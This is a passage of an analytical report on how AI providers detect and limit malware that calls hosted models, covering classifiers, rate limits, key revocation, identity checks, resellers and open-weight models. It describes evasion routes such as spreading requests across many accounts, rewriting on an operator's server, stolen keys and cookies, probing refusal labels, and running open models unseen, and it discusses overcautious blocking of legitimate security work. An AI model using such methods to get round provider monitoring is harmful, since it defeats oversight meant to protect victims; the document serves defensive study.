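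Customers also complain that they can't tell what they did wrong. A developer of ordinary business software wrote in the forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* that OpenAI's warning had not identified the prompt, the rule or what to avoid in future. They pointed out that many developers routinely build login systems, backups and data exports. Another paying user made the same complaint in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*. A provider has some reason to be vague, because an attacker could use a precise explanation to rewrite the request, but a vague warning leaves an innocent customer with little to put in an appeal.

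Anthropic's main remedy for false alarms is verified access for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* says that rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and that even approved customers may find some permitted work blocked. In an email to one customer, Anthropic (2026) offers approved organisations a form for reporting such mistakes and says that staff will review the specific block. According to the same email, some work, including ransomware development, stays blocked whatever the customer's status.

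For a small job, getting a mistaken block lifted can be more trouble than the block itself. In November 2026, an engineer asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to look for easy security improvements in their product. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped it. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) objects to having to wait days, submit an identity document and give up data-retention exemptions to finish the repair. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work, but other applicants must accept data retention.

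InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that verified security specialists could get a full answer one day and a refusal of the same request the next, and that some teams had moved such work to models on their own machines. The provider then loses those customers' business and can no longer see their requests. If mainly legitimate users leave, malicious accounts make up a larger share of those that remain, even though the provider has not stopped any more malware.

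## What rate limits, spending caps and key revocation can do

Rate limits and spending caps apply to every account, so a provider can use them without deciding who is malicious. But a self-rewriting program on one computer sends far too few requests to reach them. Key revocation works no matter how many computers the program runs on, but the provider has to know which key to revoke.

### How providers limit use

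Providers count requests and tokens per minute, and an account that exceeds either limit gets an error instead of a reply. Google also sets daily quotas for Gemini, which reset at midnight Pacific time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that its API uses a method called the token bucket. The tokens in the name are permissions to send a request, not pieces of text, so it is easier to think of them as credits. A limit of 60 requests a minute could work like this:

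1. The account starts with a full bucket of 60 credits.
2. Each request uses one credit. If the bucket is empty, the API returns an error and the client has to wait.
3. One credit comes back every second until the bucket is full again.

Suppose an account starts with 60 credits, spends one on each request and regains one each second. If it sends 60 requests in the first ten seconds, it has about ten credits left, and once those are gone it can send only one request a second. The AI company Morph describes a limit like this, in which an account can hold a full minute's allowance. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one a second, which leaves less room for bursts. Neither limit affects a program that calls once an hour.

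New customers get lower limits, which rise as they build a history of use or payment. The table compares the lowest and highest standard paid tiers in Anthropic's and Google's documentation and in OpenAI's *Rate limits*.

| Tier | How a customer qualifies | Requests per minute | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Build | $5 in credit purchases | 5,000 | $500 a month |
| OpenAI, Grow | $500 in credit purchases | 15,000 for the larger models | $200,000 a month |
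| Anthropic, Start | Usage history and account standing | 4,000 for Claude Fable 5.2 | $500 a month |
| Anthropic, Scale | Usage history and account standing | 13,000 for Claude Fable 5.2 | $200,000 a month |
| Google, Tier 1 | A linked billing account | Shown in the customer's account | $250, and $10 per ten minutes |
| Google, Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | Shown in the customer's account | $20,000 to over $100,000, and $200 per ten minutes |

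Anthropic may first place a new organisation in an Evaluation tier, below the Start tier, to prevent fraud and abuse. Google's 30-day wait has a similar effect, because somebody with a stolen payment card can spend $1,000 in a day but still has to wait the 30 days.

Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict how fast an account's traffic can grow. Anthropic's ramp limit is the account's highest recent usage per minute plus a fixed step, and it never falls below a starting amount. OpenAI advises customers who send more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A limit like this could slow fast-spreading malware whose copies share one key, but only after the malware had reached thousands of computers.

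All three companies apply their limits to an organisation or project, however many keys it has. A thief using a customer's key therefore uses up the customer's allowance, and the customer may discover the theft when their own software starts getting errors. Customers can reduce the damage by setting lower limits for individual workspaces or projects. OpenAI also recommends that companies offering its models in their own products cap each user's requests, because OpenAI's limits cover the whole company.

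### How many computers one account can serve

A limit of 60 requests a minute allows 3,600 an hour, so one account could serve 3,600 computers running the PROMPTFLUX variant that sends one request an hour, if their requests arrived evenly. To stop even one of those computers, the provider would have to set the limit below one request an hour, which would make the API useless to almost everyone.

Token limits and spending caps take effect sooner. Suppose the program is 2,000 tokens long and the instruction adds 100. Each rewrite then uses 2,100 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists its most capable model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, one rewrite costs about 10 cents, and hourly rewrites on one computer cost about $70 a month.

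| Limit on one account | Computers it could serve with hourly rewrites |
|---|---|
| 60 requests a minute | 3,600 |
| 1,000 requests a day (an invented quota) | 41 |
| Anthropic Start, 4,000 requests a minute | 240,000 |
| Anthropic Start, 100,000 output tokens a minute from Fable 5.2 | 3,000 |
| OpenAI Build, $500 a month, most capable model | 7 |
| OpenAI Grow, $200,000 a month, most capable model | About 2,900 |

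Of these published limits, only the spending cap would constrain a small operation, and its effect depends heavily on the choice of model. With a model at a hundredth of the price, $500 would pay for requests from about 700 computers. PROMPTFLUX uses a Flash model, one of Google's cheaper ones.

Cost is a weaker deterrent when the key is stolen, because the key's owner gets the bill. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* repeats a Reddit user's claim that a stolen Google Cloud key ran up $82,314 in charges in two days in February 2026, compared with the user's usual spending of about $180 a month. Under Google's Tier 1 limits, a thief spending as fast as possible would reach the $250 cap in a little over four hours, but Google applies the ten-minute limits only to some accounts, depending on their billing history and standing.

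All these limits are much less effective when the computers don't share an account. If 3,600 computers used 270 separate accounts, roughly the number of tokens reported for PROMPTSTEAL, each account would send about 13 requests an hour. Criminals who open accounts in bulk can spread the traffic even more thinly.

An operator can also avoid the limits by requesting each new version once and sending it to every infected computer. If the operator wanted a new version every hour, the provider would receive 24 requests a day, however many computers were infected. The copies would not need a key, so nobody could recover one from them. Criminals have long altered malware on their own servers before distributing it, and they could easily use a hosted model to make the changes. The infected computers must be able to reach the operator's server, so defenders can also try to block that server.

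### Slowing, refusing and asking for verification

A provider that suspects an account can respond without closing it. Google lists four steps for the Gemini API: it may contact the customer, temporarily limit usage, temporarily suspend access or, as a last resort, close the account. When Google contacts a customer about a suspension or closure, it provides a link for appeals. The table compares the main technical responses.

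| Response | Effect on an hourly rewriting program | Cost to a lawful customer | What the operator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower replies | Almost none | Waiting, which is worst in interactive work | Little, since delays have many causes |
| A weaker model | More failed rewrites | Poorer answers | The name of the model that replied |
| Refusal | No new version from that request | Lost work | That a filter objected, and often the policy area |
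| Demand for verification | Stops until a person responds | Days of delay and some loss of privacy | That the provider restricts this kind of work |
| Key revocation | No new versions with that key | Every product that uses the key fails | That the key no longer works, but not necessarily why |

Using a weaker model could harm a self-rewriting program more than it would harm most software, because each version has to produce the next. A copy that rewrites itself hourly has about a 79% chance of surviving a day if 99% of rewrites work, but only about an 8% chance if 90% work. This assumes that errors are independent and that the program keeps no earlier version to restart from.

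Refusal stops a rewrite outright if the provider recognises the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refused API request returns a normal response, not an error. If the refusal comes before the model has written anything, the response has no content, and a carelessly written program might overwrite its own code with this empty reply. The client can ask the API to retry refused requests on another model, which may still supply the code.

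Anthropic labels most refusals with a policy area, such as "cyber". OpenAI returns the code "cyber_policy" when it blocks access over suspected cyber activity. These labels help lawful customers decide whether to rephrase a request or apply for verification, but malware authors can also use them when testing a program.

Testing which cyber requests get refused can also be free, because Anthropic charges for early refusals in only three policy areas, and cyber is not one of them. The charge is meant to discourage large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and Anthropic applies it where it measures few false positives. Cyber's exclusion is therefore indirect evidence that the cyber classifiers still refuse a significant number of harmless requests. Refused requests count towards the rate limit, but this hardly restricts somebody who sends a few an hour.

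A provider could reveal less to the operator by silently switching to a weaker model, but this would also mislead customers it had flagged by mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that when Anthropic gave up silent restrictions on AI development work, it also promised to state a reason for each refusal on the API.

Once a program is running on victims' computers, its operator sees a refusal only if the program sends it on, so the operator may learn little from even a detailed one. The version of PROMPTFLUX that Google's analysts described most fully wrote Gemini's replies to a file on the infected computer.

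Requiring verification has a similar advantage, because an unattended program can't fill in a form. The operator would have to do it or switch to another account. Lawful customers can apply, but they have to wait. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a block whose error message linked to Anthropic's verification form. Approval came a few days later.

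### What revoking a key stops

The provider checks the API key on every request, so revoking a key stops it from working in every copy of a program that carries it. Antivirus companies, by contrast, have to recognise the program on each computer separately. If the key is fixed in the code, the operator can't restore access for existing copies by creating a new key, because they would keep sending the old one.

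Revoking a key doesn't remove anything from infected computers. The latest version of a self-rewriting program would stay there, and any part that doesn't need the model would still work. PROMPTFLUX, for instance, could still try to copy itself to removable drives. Revocation is more effective against programs that get their main functions from the model. Without a valid key, PROMPTSTEAL gets no commands to run, and HONESTCUE gets no second stage.

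Revoking a key may take some time to work. The security company Aikido deleted Google API keys and found that they kept working for about 23 minutes. Newer Gemini keys stopped after about a minute, and keys for service accounts, which belong to software instead of people, stopped after about five seconds. Aikido reported the delay to Google, which declined to fix it. These tests measured deletion by a customer, and Google may be able to disable a key faster when it acts against misuse.

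A 23-minute delay makes little difference for a program that rewrites itself hourly, because only about 38% of its copies would get one more rewrite in that time. The delay matters more for PROMPTSPY, which sends a request at each step on the phone's screen and could complete a whole task in 23 minutes.

PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its key remotely, so the provider would do better to close the account and any linked accounts, and to search for the program's fixed prompt in requests sent with other keys.

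The CLOSEDQUORUM malware can keep running if one of its four AI providers is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Suppose each provider has a 50% chance of finding and revoking its key within a week, independently of the others. The chance that all four do so is about 6%. If one provider's discovery led the other three to revoke their keys too, the chance would rise to about 94%, because only one provider would need to find its key.

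A key that expires automatically stops working even if nobody notices that it has been misused. Anthropic makes API keys expire every seven days for customers with Defense Access, the tier of its cyber verification programme that is open to individuals. A program that stole such a key and used it to rewrite itself every hour could do so at most 168 times. These customers have until December 15, 2026 to stop using API keys altogether. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which software proves its identity through the platform it runs on and gets a short-lived credential. Ordinary customers can replace their keys regularly, but Anthropic's suggested interval of 90 days would give the same program time for over 2,000 rewrites.

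### Reporting leaked keys and warning other providers

Companies already have an automatic system for handling keys that developers publish by mistake, which is a common kind of leak. GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, searches public projects for text that matches known key formats. GitHub (2024) announced that it would forward any exposed Anthropic keys to Anthropic, which would revoke them and notify their owners. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* describes GitHub's notice as immediate and the deactivation as automatic, but gives no times for either.

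GitHub (2025) later added patterns for recognising DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral keys, which cover three of the four services that CLOSEDQUORUM uses. GitHub says it sends some alerts to the company that issued the key, if that company belongs to its partner programme. It sends others only to the project's users, which is little help if the project belongs to a malware author.

By February 2026, Google had expanded its system for finding leaked keys and begun to block exposed keys from using Gemini, according to United Nations University. The problem was that keys for other Google services, such as Maps, could also give access to Gemini. ThaiCERT reported that the security company Quokka had found more than 35,000 exposed Google keys in a collection of over 250,000 Android apps. Although the developers who leaked such keys did nothing malicious, blocking the keys reduces the supply for malware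 authors.

A leaked key can still cause its owner trouble after it is deleted. In the forum post *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, a developer said they had deleted an exposed Gemini key but could no longer create standard keys or new projects. Testers were due to start using the developer's app that day. Nobody has confirmed the developer's report.

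GitHub's scanning doesn't reach keys inside malware that criminals send by email or leave on victims' computers. Almost all the embedded keys that Fishbein and a colleague tested had stopped working, but their results don't show how quickly that happened or whether the provider or the owner disabled them.

Warnings between model providers are harder to automate. A key works only with the provider that issued it, so other providers have to look for something else, such as the malware's prompt, the addresses it connects from or the payment details behind the account. Some of this is customers' personal data, which a provider can't share freely.

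In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, three of the four companies whose models CLOSEDQUORUM uses, were not among the founders.

Outside researchers can warn several providers at once. Talos has made its CAIRN toolkit open source, and TechSpot reports that the toolkit gives each sample an identifier for comparison with known malware. Fetterman used it to find about 20 more examples of malware that uses AI. A researcher who recovers such a program can send each provider the key it issued, along with the shared prompt, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's key in the SesameOp case. None of the published accounts of these cases gives the time between a warning and when the provider revoked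 a key.

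## Identity checks and the trade in stolen or resold access

Know-your-customer checks make it slower and more expensive to replace an account the provider has closed, and they give the provider some information about who its customers are. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic ask little of most customers and much more of those who want help with advanced security work. PROMPTFLUX needed only an API key for one of Google's cheaper models.

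### What providers ask for

A customer typically opens an ordinary account with an email address and often a phone number that can receive a code. Adding a payment card or prepaid credit raises the account's limits. None of this reliably shows who the customer is, because criminals can rent phone numbers and steal cards.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two stricter checks that the company may require before a customer can use certain products, features or models. For the identity check, the customer photographs an original, unexpired government ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, photocopies and digital IDs. For the business check, an organisation gives its legal name, address and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with business or tax records.

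The identity check dates from April 2025, when OpenAI was considering making it mandatory for some future models, according to *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025). On OpenAI's developer forum, one customer later complained of meeting the check when trying to use o3 (*“Organization could not be verified”*), and another when trying to use GPT-5. OpenAI's current instructions don't list the models that require it. The company may also ask existing users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services and, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, it makes no exceptions.

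| Check | What it gives access to | What the customer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign-up | Standard models with low limits | Email address, often a phone number |
| Payment | Higher rate limits and spending caps | Card or prepaid credit |
| OpenAI identity verification | Some models and features, including o3 and GPT-5 in 2025 | Government photo ID, sometimes a selfie |
| OpenAI business verification | Some products, including advertising | Legal name, address, official documents |
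| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer refusals of defensive security work | Information for vetting; stronger login security for the most permissive models |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | A specialised security model | Membership of a restricted programme, plus separate approval |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Security work that Claude's safeguards would otherwise block | An application and an identity document |

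### Verified access for security work

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at three levels of access. When a user asked for code to exploit a published software flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 refused. The version for verified defenders wrote the code and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but refused to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a small group under closer supervision, also prepared the live attack.

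Verification unlocks tasks such as malware analysis, so it helps the analyst from the earlier example who asks a model to explain a recovered copy of PROMPTFLUX. It would help PROMPTFLUX's author less, because a criminal who passed the vetting would still have to get past OpenAI's safeguards, which block help with stealth, keeping malware on a computer and deploying it.

OpenAI has since added more levels. In August 2026 it divided its Daybreak security programme into Blue and Red tiers and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a stronger model that finds exploitable vulnerabilities and confirms they are real. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved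 customers would get it at first, because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. The software directory TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) lists the conditions for access as Daybreak Red membership, further approval for this model, and multi-factor login through the customer's own identity system.

Verified-access programmes restrict the use of models to find and exploit vulnerabilities, but self-rewriting software only needs a model that can rewrite a script, and many models that can do this require no identity check. Verified access is therefore more useful for making strict filters tolerable than for blocking such software. If security professionals can apply for an exemption, the provider can refuse more of the suspicious requests from everyone else.

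### What a check contributes

An identity check most directly affects the price of a new account. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas et al., 2014) studied the market in Google accounts that sellers had registered in bulk with phone numbers. The researchers bought 4,695 of these accounts over ten months. Prices fell by 30 to 40% while sellers could get numbers from free internet phone services, until Google penalised verifications from the phone carriers that sellers abused most. The study is old and isn't about AI accounts, so its prices don't carry over, but it suggests that a phone check stays expensive to pass only if the provider keeps monitoring how people pass it.

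The type of identity check affects how hard it is to replace closed accounts. In a hypothetical case, an operator wants to keep 270 accounts running, and the provider closes each one after a week, so the operator needs about 1,160 new accounts a month. If each account requires a phone number that costs 50 cents, the numbers cost $580 a month. If each requires a different person's identity document, the operator has to find 1,160 documents a month, and possibly people whose faces match them. An operator who needs only one account at a time has to find four or five documents a month, or just one in total if the provider never notices the misuse.

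An identity check can also reduce how confident a provider needs to be that an account is malicious before closing it. Suppose that closing a legitimate account does 10 units of harm, and that closing a malicious one prevents only 10 because its operator is back the next day. The provider should then close only accounts that are more likely than not to be malicious. If a document check keeps the operator away for longer, so that closure prevents 90 units of harm, the provider should close any account with more than a 10% chance of being malicious.

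But mistaken bans also do more harm. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a customer it bans by mistake can't easily start again. If a wrongful closure now does 40 units of harm, the threshold rises again, to about 31%.

The limit of one account per person makes it harder for one operator to run many. The limit was looser at first. According to the forum post *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, in 2025 each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, which works out to about four a year per person. Criminals can still use other people's documents, but each extra detail the provider collects is one more that they might accidentally reuse across accounts. Shared payment methods helped Anthropic link the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek.

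An identity document also gives investigators a name. The name is most useful when a case goes to the police, since a provider can close an account without knowing who owns it. But the name may belong to someone who sold or lost their passport.

### Stolen keys and sessions

Providers check the identity of the person who opens an account, so a thief who steals that person's API key or login session can use the account without being checked. Investigators who follow the name on the account will reach the victim. PROMPTSTEAL may have used stolen tokens.

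In August 2026, Anthropic told some Claude users that malware had copied their login sessions. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) explains why two-factor authentication doesn't prevent this. After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps the user signed in. Anyone who copies the cookie can use the account without logging in, so they are never asked for the second factor.

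Anthropic signed the affected users out, which made the stolen cookies useless. It also removed the users' saved payment methods, refunded unauthorised charges and warned them to clean their computers before signing back in, because any malware still there could copy the new session. Anthropic identified at least six types of malware behind the thefts, all general-purpose programs that collect saved passwords and cookies of every kind, so the thieves may not have been looking for Claude accounts in particular.

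The best figures on this trade come from Okta, which sells login systems. *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes Okta's analysis of one collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram on August 2, 2026.

| Contents of the collection | Number |
|---|---|
| Infected computers | 5,871, in 162 countries |
| Readable login tokens, all services | 44,791 |
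| Readable login tokens probably for AI services | 555 |
| Encrypted login tokens, mostly OpenAI's | 2,937 |
| Login tokens that had not expired | 1,843 |
| Working API keys for AI services | 24 |

That is about one working API key for every 245 computers. Login tokens were far more common, but they are designed for a person using a website, so malware that calls an API would need extra software to use them. The collection would have supplied few ready-made keys. But it was only one file, and the thieves may have sold the most valuable keys before publishing the rest.

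Customers can make stolen credentials less useful by restricting their use to approved network addresses. A restricted key wouldn't work in copies of PROMPTFLUX on strangers' computers. Google's Chrome browser can also tie a session to one device, so that a copied cookie fails elsewhere. Neither measure would stop QUIETVAULT, because it prompts the AI tools on the victim's own computer.

A verified account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one because the provider refuses fewer of its requests. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of Trusted Access who use its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant login security. Organisations can instead confirm that their own login systems resist phishing. This protects passwords but doesn't by itself stop malware from copying a session after login. Anthropic has decided to end API keys for its Defense Access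 customers, which addresses the problem of stolen keys.

### Resellers and pooled accounts

Resellers stand between the provider and the people using the model. Many are lawful, including OpenRouter and companies that build a hosted model into their own products. Even if the provider checks a reseller thoroughly, it may know nothing about the reseller's users. Lawful resellers can help by giving each user a separate identifier. Illicit resellers have no reason to do this because anonymity is part of the service they sell.

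In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the tools behind illicit access. UNC6201, a group linked to China, tried to use a publicly available script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The script supposedly automates the whole process, including CAPTCHAs and text-message verification codes. UNC5673, also linked to China, used relay software to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Other tools disguise the browser to hide that many accounts are used from the same computer.

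Google's analysts thought that attackers used these methods to get free trials, avoid usage limits and keep working after bans. They did not publish the number of accounts, the cost of each or how often automated registration succeeded. Their findings are good evidence that state-backed groups want a steady supply of disposable accounts, but they don't show how well any particular check works. Most of the tools also have lawful uses, such as managing a company's own API keys.

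Criminals also sell access as a finished product, whose buyers never go through the model provider's checks. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones, as the sellers of Xanthorox did. The security company Rapid7 reports that FraudGPT, a criminal chatbot, has likewise become little more than a wrapper around commercial APIs. Most of its buyers want help with phishing pages and scam scripts, not complex malware.

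These sellers need API keys, and many steal them. Google's analysts described a thriving black market supplied partly through security flaws in open-source tools that manage AI accounts. Some of the affected platforms are popular with people whose governments restrict access to AI services, so using an unofficial relay is weak evidence of criminal intent. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several software projects, including LiteLLM, which companies use to connect to many AI providers. Google's analysts warned that this could have exposed many API keys.

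By November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was linking resold access to a rise in attacks. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the centre's explanation that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The centre did not say how much of the rise came from each. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had reported that restricted access was becoming less of an obstacle and that underground markets were selling models with their safeguards already bypassed.

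A relay hides the user but usually has to pass on the text of the request. If PROMPTFLUX used one, Google could still search for its fixed instruction, whichever account the request came from. To recognise one of its model's replies coming back an hour later as source code, Google would have to compare requests across all the relay's accounts, because the next request might arrive through a different one. Closing an account would probably cut off many users, but only briefly.

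### What the law requires

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. It would have covered companies that rent out computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. These companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

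The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first, on identifying foreign cloud customers, in January 2021. Joe Biden signed the second, which added the reports on AI training, in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2021 order remained in force, but the department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025.

Even a final rule might not have applied to a model API. Gemini customers send text to Google's software and get a reply, but they don't run their own software on Google's machines. A self-rewriting program runs its new code on the infected computer, so that code doesn't need rented computing resources.

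In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no immediate way to tell which users were foreign nationals, which suggests that model providers had no general duty to identify foreign customers.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to partners that the Trump administration had approved. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI complied but didn't want such approval to become the norm. A presidential order from the same month set up a voluntary process for the government to vet the most advanced systems, but not the people who use them, for up to 30 days before release.

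The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't prescribe identity checks. Its accompanying code of practice lists limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. By contrast, China's rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023 and cover AI-generated text as well as images and sound, require providers to verify users' identities, for example by phone number or national identity number.

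### The argument for checks on computing power

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that the US government should make companies that rent out computing power identify their largest customers, much as banks do. Developers need enormous amounts of computing power to train the most advanced models, so these companies are well placed to notice who is building one. Checks would also close a gap in export controls, because a foreign company that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent them. A cloud company can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't easily take back a chip after its sale.

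Egan and Heim wanted the checks to apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time. Cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. They also thought that other countries would need similar rules for the scheme to work in the long term.

A self-rewriting program would fall far below any such threshold. A model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to process each token needs roughly 200 billion calculations per token. At 4,100 tokens per rewrite, one computer running hourly rewrites for a year would use about 7 × 10^18 calculations. Biden's 2023 order set its main reporting threshold for training a model at 10^26 calculations, about what 14 million such computers would use in a year. Identity checks would have to cover ordinary API customers to catch these programs, which would give the usual objections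 to such checks more weight.

Many developers worry first about privacy. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* objects that others could obtain biometric data if a company that holds it goes bankrupt or gets hacked. A post in the forum thread on o3 warns that an outside company handles OpenAI's verification, so customers have to trust two businesses. Egan and Heim's scheme is less intrusive in one respect, because a cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses without reading the customer's data. A model provider could also reduce the risk by having the outside company report only whether a customer passed and then delete the documents. But the provider would then lack the customer's name, which makes the check useful to investigators.

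Checks also exclude some legitimate customers. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, an independent developer describes completing every step and still losing the chance to use GPT-5, apparently with no way to retry. The developer's story is unconfirmed, but OpenAI says its staff can't manually override a result or give further details about a decision. It accepts documents only from supported countries and territories. Customers who fail keep the access they already had, so the check is less harmful than a ban. If a provider required a check for every account, people without acceptable documents might turn to unofficial resellers, which would make criminals using those resellers harder to identify.

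The cost depends on how many people the provider checks. In the earlier invented example, 50 of 1,000,000 accounts belonged to malware. If a document check costs $2, checking everyone costs $2 million, or $40,000 for each malware account, even if the check stops all of them. Checking only the 1,045 or so accounts that the first monitor flagged costs about $2,100, or less than $50 for each of the 45 malware accounts it caught. Egan and Heim's threshold also keeps the burden away from most customers. A flagged customer whose key had been stolen would pass the check, but the request would give them a reason to look for the theft.

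## Open-weight models and programs that need no provider

Misuse classifiers, rate limits, key revocation and identity checks all need a company that receives the program's requests. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without such a company. If these models can rewrite code well enough on affordable hardware, the author of a self-rewriting program would not need Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a program rewrote itself through an open model for many cycles, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

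### Rewriting existing malware

The closest example is *LLMalMorph* (Akil, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used an open model to rewrite ten Windows malware programs whose source code was already public. The programs ranged from 230 to about 8,000 lines of C or C++. The model was Codestral, which the French company Mistral released in 2024. It has 22 billion parameters, is a 12 GB download, and ran on one RTX 3090, a graphics card made for gaming PCs.

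Software took one function at a time from the program, had the model rewrite it and put the new version back. A researcher then fixed any errors that stopped the program from compiling. This produced 618 variants, of which 449 (73%) triggered a smaller share of VirusTotal's scanners than the original.

Most of these variants did not evade every scanner. For example, 83% of scanners flagged the original Dexter, which attacks shop payment terminals, and an average of 72% flagged its variants. Detection fell most for the simplest program, from 72% to an average of 41%. One of the least-detected variants in the experiment still set off 29% of the scanners.

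The researchers also tested whether the variants still worked. They ran the programs in isolation, recorded which Windows functions they called, and counted a variant as working if it kept at least 96% of the original's sequence of calls. Among the variants with lower detection rates, the share that worked ranged from 20% for the Conti ransomware to 86% for another ransomware program, RedPetya. The simple average over the ten programs is about 52%. If that share held for all 449 variants with lower detection rates, roughly 230 of the 618 variants were harder to detect and still worked.

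The repairs took a researcher 13.67 hours in total, or about 80 seconds per variant. A criminal preparing malware can spare that time, but a program running unattended on a victim's computer has nobody to make the repairs. Its errors also accumulate with each rewrite. By the same calculation as for weaker hosted models, a program that rewrote itself hourly would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a day, even at RedPetya's 86%. A script like PROMPTFLUX might do better because it doesn't need compiling.

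Altering malware doesn't require a language model. Akil and colleagues compared a language model's variants of four programs with those from Malguise, a research tool that modifies compiled programs without such a model. Between 62% and 78% of VirusTotal's scanners flagged Malguise's variants, while averages for the model's variants ranged from 63% to 72%. Malguise made only one variant of each program, so the comparison is rough, but the model's advantage was small at best.

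The scanners in this experiment mostly examine files without running them, so the results don't show whether security software on a victim's computer would have stopped the variants once they started. The model also rewrote each human-written function only once. A self-rewriting program would have to repeatedly rewrite the model's own output.

### PromptLock

In late August 2025, the security company ESET found files on VirusTotal that used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write scripts while running. ESET named the program PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET (2025) already called it a proof of concept in its announcement of August 29, but iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* says ESET took it for working ransomware made by criminals.

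PromptLock came from New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. Researchers had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal during testing without labelling it as academic work, and according to iTnews, it didn't function outside the laboratory. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers contacted ESET and pointed to their new paper. ESET then said that the prototype "closely resembles" the samples, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025). NYU Tandon's page *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* now lists PromptLock as another name for the project.

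*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed program that asks a model for a script for each step of an attack, runs the script, and asks the model whether it worked. If it didn't, the model tries again. The program never replaces its own code, so this is runtime code generation, not self-rewriting.

The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b (a 14 GB download) and gpt-oss-120b (65 GB). They set up a Windows PC, a company server and a small industrial controller, with ten sets of files for each. The models ran on a separate machine on the same local network as the computers under attack. To fit the larger model, that machine had two data-centre graphics cards with 45 GB of memory each.

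Encryption ran successfully on the company server in 90% of attempts with the larger model and 80% with the smaller one. All of the larger model's successful runs implemented the specified cipher correctly, but only one of the smaller model's eight did. Both models succeeded every time at writing simple scripts that list a computer's files. A 14 GB model therefore seems able to write a script easily, but getting every detail right is harder.

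The larger model was also more likely to refuse. It completed the step of reading private files in only 10% to 40% of attempts, depending on the computer, while the smaller model did so in 90% to 100%. Safety training therefore gave some protection even with no provider involved. But the attack continued after a refusal, and someone who runs their own model can retry indefinitely without losing an account.

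Raz and colleagues chose open models partly because they expected commercial providers to block such requests and revoke their keys, so provider controls didn't prevent the experiment. The prototype made no attempt to spread, survive a restart or evade security software, so its success rates measure a much easier task than a real attack.

### How much the versions differ

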